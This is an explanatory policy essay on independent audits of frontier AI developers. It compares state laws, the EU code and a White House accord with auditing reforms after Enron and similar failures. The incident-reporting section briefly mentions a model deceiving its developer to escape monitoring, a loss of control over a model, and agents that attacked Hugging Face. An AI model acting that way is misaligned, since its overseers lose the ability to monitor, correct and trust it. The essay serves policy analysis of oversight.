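The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide what an IVO must know, how it should manage conflicts of interest, and when it should lose its approval. An earlier version, described in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a new commission for this work. The agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Applicants propose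 their own tests and methods. Once approved, an IVO reports each year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it does not have to publish its findings about a company.

SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire an IVO, although Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* quotes the bill's author as saying that California is "taking the lead". The bill's main incentive for getting an audit is that, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that meets an identified standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer might also hire a Californian IVO for its Illinois audit, which would give SB 813 more practical effect than it has alone.

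Virginia is studying IVOs, but the study places no duty on developers. The federal "Great American AI Act" is still a draft, so it requires no audits either. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that Congress remains at an impasse and that President Trump continues to oppose federal AI legislation.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

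Under the safety chapter, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to the company's own tests. A company is exempt if the model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process, or if the company looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment.

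Evaluators under the EU code therefore look mainly at models, while auditors in Illinois will look mainly at the company. A company's own staff can carry out the code's check on its risk management.

The EU can impose much larger fines, up to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in worldwide revenue. The fines are for breaking the AI Act, not the code, so even a company that refused to sign the code could be fined.

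### The White House Accord

Trump and leaders of the six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems.
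2. An internal team ensures that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The second layer resembles the internal audit team Schuett recommended, except that the Accord's team must also make sure problems get fixed. If its members designed the fixes, they would later audit their own work.

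The fourth layer may be a problem for some signatories. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the nonprofit Foundation, not the company's board, so it is unclear whether it would count. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to choose the directors, and the Accord does not define "independent".

The September document contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some deadlines with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same date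 to review compliance, which is a weaker promise than the others. As Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The December White House statement also changed the description of the auditor's job. In the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, while in the statement, companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". A company could meet the second description by paying for more tests of its models, without letting anyone examine how its managers respond to bad results.

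National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the agreement creates no penalties, names no agency to supervise it, and sets no technical standards for the auditors to apply. The minimum standards due in January are internal, so six companies could adopt six different sets. The four layers also do not include publishing the auditor's report, so outsiders may learn that a company hired an auditor but not what the auditor found.

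Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it could also have some legal force. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break them. This seems plausible for a promise to hire an auditor by a certain date, but much less so for a promise to "aim to" hold a meeting or for a dispute over whether controls are good enough.

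### A weak framework, faithfully followed

Both SB 315 and the Accord have auditors compare a company's conduct mainly with its own policies. The following example is hypothetical, but SB 315 would not clearly prevent it.

Suppose a developer's framework makes three promises about cyberattacks: staff will test each new model for two days, they will treat it as dangerous only if it can shut down a national power grid without human help, and the head of product will then decide whether to release it. The company keeps all three. An auditor finds two days of test logs, a result below the threshold and the head of product's signature, and reports that the company followed its framework.

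An auditor applying a good outside standard would ask whether two days is long enough, whether a model that can shut down a hospital is also dangerous, and whether someone with a launch target should decide alone. The company could fail on all three points even if its conduct stayed the same.

Suppose a rival promises three weeks of testing and approval by a board committee, but stops testing after 18 days to meet a launch date. Its audit would record a deviation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. The rival is safer than the first company but has a worse report. It could avoid another deviation next year by promising two weeks, which SB 315 would allow as long as the company published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

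The Illinois auditor has some grounds to object. When assessing internal controls, the auditor could criticise a process in which the head of product decides alone. The framework must also explain how the company incorporates national and international standards, though the law does not require the company to adopt any particular one. "Generally accepted auditing standards" govern how auditors work, so they don't determine how safe a model must be.

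The weakness matters in practice because, as SaferAI's low scores showed, existing frameworks promise so little.

A reasonable argument for starting with companies' own policies is that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, as National Law Review warns. An industry body could update its standards faster than a legislature could update the law. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that a proposal from Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, prompted the talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a joint body. Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The planned body would test models before release, but it would not have helped with the head of product in the example unless it also set standards for how companies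 make decisions.

### Reporting incidents between audits

These laws also require incident reports, because an annual audit is too slow for an emergency. In Illinois, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, or within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also allows 72 hours. California allows 15 days, with the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Deadlines under the EU code range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

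The Illinois definition would probably have excluded most of the incidents that became public in 2026. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone or does catastrophic harm. The posts on the German wiki, the Medicare breach and the false tip in Philadelphia physically hurt nobody. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face met that definition.

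Even a reported incident might stay secret. Illinois exempts the reports from public-records requests. Its annual summaries for legislators, which start by January 2029, will be anonymous and combined, so they may show how many incidents there were but not which company had them. OpenAI and Anthropic now voluntarily publish cases that these laws would not have required them to report.

### Cost and fragmentation

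Supporters of mandatory audits argue that disclosure alone leaves companies to judge themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. Critics of the Accord say audits are not enough unless someone outside the company can act on the results. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the promise of independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency, not to company leaders. The White House adviser David Sacks replied that existing law would punish companies that neglected security, but safety advocates object that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

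Illinois's audit requirement remained contentious among some industry groups, Freeman Mathis & Gary report. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* describes amendments that responded to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others. Lawmakers clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. They also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits.

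The auditor's fee is a weak reason to oppose audits of companies this large. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost the smallest company covered by SB 315 at most about 0.12% of its revenue. Staff time and delayed releases might cost much more. Audits also add people who could leak a secret or lose a password. To address that risk, SB 315 lets companies restrict how auditors handle documents, but the restrictions could make the audit slower and less thorough.

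Fragmentation across states is a more serious concern, at least for the future. "You've got 50 states running in 50 different directions," Sacks said in December 2025, quoted in FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also describes an emerging patchwork.

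So far, though, the frontier safety laws are quite similar. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that California, New York and Illinois use the same basic template, and Illinois also bars its cities and counties from adding their own rules for frontier models. A company can meet all three states' incident deadlines by following the shortest. Only Illinois requires an audit, so state audit requirements don't yet conflict. The objection would be much stronger if ten states each required a different audit.

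SB 315 offers a way to avoid that. If federal rules require equivalent audits and incident reports, Illinois can let developers comply with those instead. The Accord probably would not qualify, since it is not a law and lacks most of what Illinois requires. Industry groups that dislike separate state audits therefore have a reason to support a federal audit law that is at least as strict as Illinois's.

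### Board decisions and public statements

| Regime | Does an outside check reach board decisions? | Does it reach public statements? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Partly: the release process and the powers of senior staff | Partly: statements about catastrophic risk and the framework |
| California, SB 53, and New York, RAISE Act | No audit | No audit |
| California, SB 813 | Possibly, if a company volunteers | Possibly, if a company volunteers |
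| EU Code of Practice | No; the board receives an assessment that can be internal | No |
| White House Accord | No; a board committee receives the auditor's report | No |

An Illinois auditor could examine a board's decision to release a model if the company's framework assigned that decision to the board. If the framework left it to managers, the auditor would have less reason to ask what the directors knew. Under the Accord, directors receive the audit, so they should learn more about the company's controls, but nobody outside the company would check what they did with the information.

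The Illinois audit covers public statements about catastrophic risk because Section 10 bans misleading ones. An auditor who found that a company had published a 94% refusal rate but recorded 71% in its test log would have to consider whether the company had broken that ban. A false claim that a chatbot was safe for teenagers would usually fall outside the audit. The emails from the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition would too, since none of these regimes has an auditor check what a company pays others to say.

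## Who would check the auditors?

No public body yet inspects the work of AI developers' auditors, although California is setting up a registry for them. Congress created such an inspector for accounting firms in the United States after the Enron scandal. Its history is a useful model but also a warning, because by 2026 outsiders had begun to doubt the inspector too.

An audit can be accurate and still nearly worthless. Suppose a developer asks three firms how they would test its safeguards against cyberattacks, and hires the one with the easiest test. The developer limits the audit to the version of the model that customers use, which leaves out the less restricted version its staff use. It then gives the auditor logs from its twelve best test runs. The auditor truthfully reports that the customer version passed in every run examined, and the developer advertises its models as "independently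 audited for safety". To prevent this, rules would have to cover who picks the auditor, who sets the scope, where the evidence comes from and what the developer may say about the result.

### Enron, Wirecard and the 737 MAX

Enron, a Texas energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships it kept off its books. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. A U.S. Senate report found that Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Andersen had helped design some of the partnership deals, so it was auditing its own work, which most of Enron's directors saw as an advantage.

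The fees gave Enron power over people who objected. In March 2001 Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from oversight of the Enron work at Enron's request, and the directors said they never knew. Rick Antle, a Yale accounting professor, told the Los Angeles Times (2002), "If you tell your client ‘no’ too many times, you don’t have a client." He added that nobody yet knew whether the fees had influenced Andersen's judgement. Andersen said that its audit was rigorous and that Enron had withheld information about one partnership, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (2002). Both claims could be true, but an auditor will struggle to find out what a client is withholding if the client can have a critic reassigned.

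Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably did not exist. The money was supposed to be in Asian bank accounts run by a trustee. The Financial Times reported that for three years Wirecard's auditor, EY, had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, without asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held the money. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud, but that is only a partial defence, because auditors ask for outside confirmation in case the client is lying.

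AI auditors should likewise take test logs from the system that recorded them, not from a folder a manager has prepared. The first transcripts OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators were a prepared selection of this kind.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, left much of the checking of the 737 MAX to its manufacturer, Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Some of Boeing's own employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts who objected. Congress limited self-certification of critical systems in 2020 and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

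Delegation also makes it harder for a regulator to notice problems, because its staff lose the expertise to question the manufacturer. The EU's code of practice carries some of this risk, since it lets an AI company's own employees carry out the check on its risk management.

### What the reforms after Enron changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. It made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, so managers no longer chose who checked them. A new partner must take charge of the audit every five years. An accounting firm generally cannot audit a company whose finance chief worked on that audit within the past year.

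The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers accounting firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines firms. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years. Inspectors choose which audits to review mainly by risk and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on each inspection.

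Auditors still depend on clients for their income. Brundage and colleagues note that PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for lax attention to detail and following procedures so mechanically that they might miss larger problems. New conflicts have also appeared as private-equity investors have bought into accounting firms. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that one PCAOB board member has asked for comments on what these investments mean for auditors' independence.

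In 2023, inspectors concluded that the four largest firms had lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 26% of the audits examined. The rate was 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The accounts in those audits were not necessarily wrong, and the rate across all audits may be lower because inspectors look for risky ones.

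CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a commentary on the new figures, argues that the last drop is implausibly large. The earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and the commentary estimates the odds of such a large drop happening by chance at about 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can challenge a draft inspection report, and the board can then remove findings without telling the public. The commentary suggests that this happened but describes the idea as speculative.

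There are more favourable explanations. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, calls the lower rates meaningful progress in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). The rate could also have fallen because the inspectors selected different audits. The PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, retired from EY in 2019 after forty years there, according to the SEC (2026), which appointed him. There is no public evidence that he softened any findings, but outsiders cannot check because the law keeps the drafts confidential. An inspector of AI auditors could reduce such doubt by publishing how many draft findings it dropped, and why.

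Discipline is slow for a similar reason. The PCAOB must keep its investigations secret until it settles or decides them. According to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), the SEC's chief accountant says firms therefore "slow roll" their cases so that clients hear about them only years later.

### Paying the auditor from a pool

The best direct evidence on the auditee-pays model comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants. About half kept the existing system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors of these plants tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Plants often paid less for an audit than the required measurements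 would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' visits, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors' reports became much more accurate. The plants also cut their pollution, probably because they could no longer buy a favourable report.

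The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much the pool would have achieved without the rechecks. The audits in the experiment also covered something that a second technician could measure again. An inspector could likewise rerun a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but could not check in the same way whether a safety committee had taken its job seriously. Random assignment would also need more qualified AI auditors than now exist.

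Brundage and colleagues suggest other sources of money, including insurers, large business customers and a levy on the industry. Insurers have a financial interest in an accurate report, though mainly about losses they would have to cover. A disaster larger than the policy limit would cost the insurer no more than one that just reached it. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular model, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Illinois's audit law and the White House Accord, however, both let the developer choose its auditor.

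A levy creates its own risk, because whoever sets it can underfund the auditors. The PCAOB is an example, although its levy pays inspectors rather than auditors. Most of its money comes from a fee on listed companies and brokers, which the SEC (2026) cut by 18.4% for 2026.

### What each safeguard costs

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fees paid through a pool or regulator | A critical report costs the auditor future work | Whoever controls the money can cut it or favour certain auditors |
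| Rotation | An auditor grows too close to a client | Each new auditor must learn the company's systems again |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors hope for a job at the client or judge former colleagues | Excludes many of the few people with the right skills |
| Disclosure of financial ties | Readers do not know about a conflict | The conflict remains |
| Liability | Careless auditors pay nothing for the harm | Auditors may refuse the riskiest clients or write cautious, empty reports |
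| Accreditation | Anyone can claim to be an auditor | Requirements can go out of date and keep out new firms |
| Public inspection of auditors | Nobody notices poor audits | Covers a sample, usually after the event, and depends on political support |

Several of these safeguards are harder to apply in AI than in accounting because the field is so small. Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor specialising in frontier AI might have only four or five possible clients, so it would probably need other kinds of work to stay below that limit. Rotation is also harder, because a developer that changes auditors every few years could soon run out of them.

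Many experts also hold shares in the companies they might audit, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from holding shares in the company and make everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question. This seems a sensible compromise, provided the lead auditor directs the audit rather than simply signing a former employee's work.

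Liability did not protect Enron's investors, even though the company's auditor, Andersen, had plenty of reason to be careful. Andersen lost its whole business over the scandal, which put 28,000 people out of work, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. A further problem is that AI auditors are tiny compared with the harm a model could do or with the developer that might sue them over a bad report. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour", or legal protection, for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They warn against making it so broad that neither the auditor nor the developer would be liable for harm.

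### Schellman's criticism of the White House Accord

*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), a Fortune article by the head of the assurance firm Schellman, identifies a critical gap in the Accord, which does not say who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might even hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them. If an auditor examined only a few risks, customers might mistake the result for approval of the whole system.

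Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent checks on the quality of audits. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it could profit from rules that favour accredited firms. Her description of the Accord is still correct, and the deadlines announced in December cover when companies must hire an auditor, not who qualifies. Her remedy calls for more caution, because if existing accounting and security firms wrote the entry requirements, they might shut out small research groups that know more about how models misbehave. Desai says that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither kind of experience qualifies someone to assess everything.

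### Too few auditors and too many checklists

At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The six companies in the Accord all need an auditor by the end of December, and they may want the same people.

Brundage and colleagues think there could soon be enough auditors for basic audits, though not for the most demanding ones. They suggest training academics, including graduate students, and having large accounting or security firms hire specialists as subcontractors. They also point to product testing, where steady demand produced a large industry of laboratories. But that industry took decades to grow, and a rule that suddenly creates demand for hundreds of audits could reward whoever produces them fastest. Requiring the first audits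 only of the largest developers, as Illinois does, would help.

An old complaint about audits, not specific to AI, is that they encourage box-ticking. Once people know what an auditor will check, they may improve that without reducing the underlying risk. For example, a developer whose auditor counts safety meetings can hold more meetings. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed standards can be actively harmful because AI changes so quickly. A standard written for ChatGPT when it was a text-only chatbot would soon have missed the risks of its newer models and tools. They also think that internal audits easily become safety-washing.

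Their answer is a permanent board that keeps revising how auditors work and looks at the development process and safety culture as well as the finished model. Brundage and colleagues would similarly keep the goals stable and let the methods change. They add that auditors need room for professional judgement, but that too much lets a company choose an auditor who will reach the judgement it wants. An inspector could limit this by having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. If the two often disagreed about the same evidence, that would mean either the standard was too vague or one of them was doing poor work.

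### Government inspectors

A government inspector does not depend on the company for business and can have a legal right to its records. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine systems of inspection and audit, including those for aircraft, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Governments tended to do more of the work themselves where risks were severe, information was sensitive and the industry had few companies. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies run the most sensitive tests of AI models, and that private auditors under public oversight examine company governance and most security.

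This division would leave private auditors with most of the questions about boards, safety committees and release decisions. Stein and colleagues argue that governance audits are already routine elsewhere and rarely expose dangerous secrets. But they say companies should choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. Nobody has standardised how to judge whether a developer tested a model enough, so the argument for private auditors is weaker if the developer picks them. They describe how industries divide the work but did not measure which arrangement is most effective.

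Public inspection on this scale would be expensive. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States might need hundreds of staff. They based this on the size of its AI industry in 2024, so the number could now be higher. Many of the staff would need technical skills that AI companies pay far more for than governments do. Without those skills, they might rely on the developer's own experts, as the FAA relied on Boeing's.

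More inspections do not necessarily change behaviour either. In a second part of the Gujarat experiment, retired officials raised the number of government inspections per plant from about two to four a year. The plants received more citations, but in the preliminary results their pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues think this was because any penalty was still several steps away. An inspector who could only write to an AI company might have the same difficulty.

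Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors overseen by a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could pay higher salaries than a government agency, and it could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. A government would approve its standards. They suggest letting several governments appoint its board and including many people from outside AI and auditing, so that it would be harder for one government or industry to control. This would have made changes like those at the PCAOB in 2026 harder. It would also take longer to set up, and governments that disagree about AI might struggle to agree on the board's members.

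### Could a board like Meta's decide?

A different model is Meta's Oversight Board, which the company created to review decisions about what people may post on its platforms. If the Board rules that a post should stay up or come down, Meta must comply. In one recent case, Meta removed a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned about scams, then restored it after the Board overruled the removal. By mid-2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions, as two of its members report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026).

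The Board can only recommend changes to Meta's wider policies. It has made more than 300 recommendations and counts about 75% as adopted in whole or in part. That share is respectable, but it is the Board's own count, and a partly adopted recommendation may omit what mattered most. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), by a founding Board member, acknowledges that Meta chose many of the first members and is still the Board's only funder, through a trust. The Board now recruits its own members. The founding member publicly denounced Meta's retreat from content moderation, but the Board had no power to stop it.

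Yoshino and Lemos recommend similar boards for AI companies, with money the company cannot take back, fixed terms for members, published reasons and a clear distinction between orders and advice. They also want standards that the company cannot change whenever it finds them inconvenient. That last condition matters because companies can change their commitments, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

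This kind of panel is not well suited to decisions about releasing AI models. A panel can usually judge a post from the post itself and its context, and Meta can restore it later if the first decision was wrong. To judge a new model, the panel would need weeks of confidential test results and people who understood them. The developer may be unable to reverse a mistaken release, especially if anyone can download the model. The founding member also thinks a board is too slow for AI if it responds only to individual cases after harm has occurred. A board could more realistically rule on a narrow question before release, such as whether managers had answered a formal objection from the safety team.

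The board would be better suited to judging public claims. A statement such as "outside experts tested this model thoroughly" has fixed wording and can be judged on its own, and a company can correct it without changing the product. Published rulings could also gradually settle what words like "thoroughly" and "independent" mean. The company would have to agree in advance to publish any correction as prominently as the original claim, and to let auditors give the board records that the board could read but not publish. Without those records, the board could only compare one public statement with another, as outside researchers already do.
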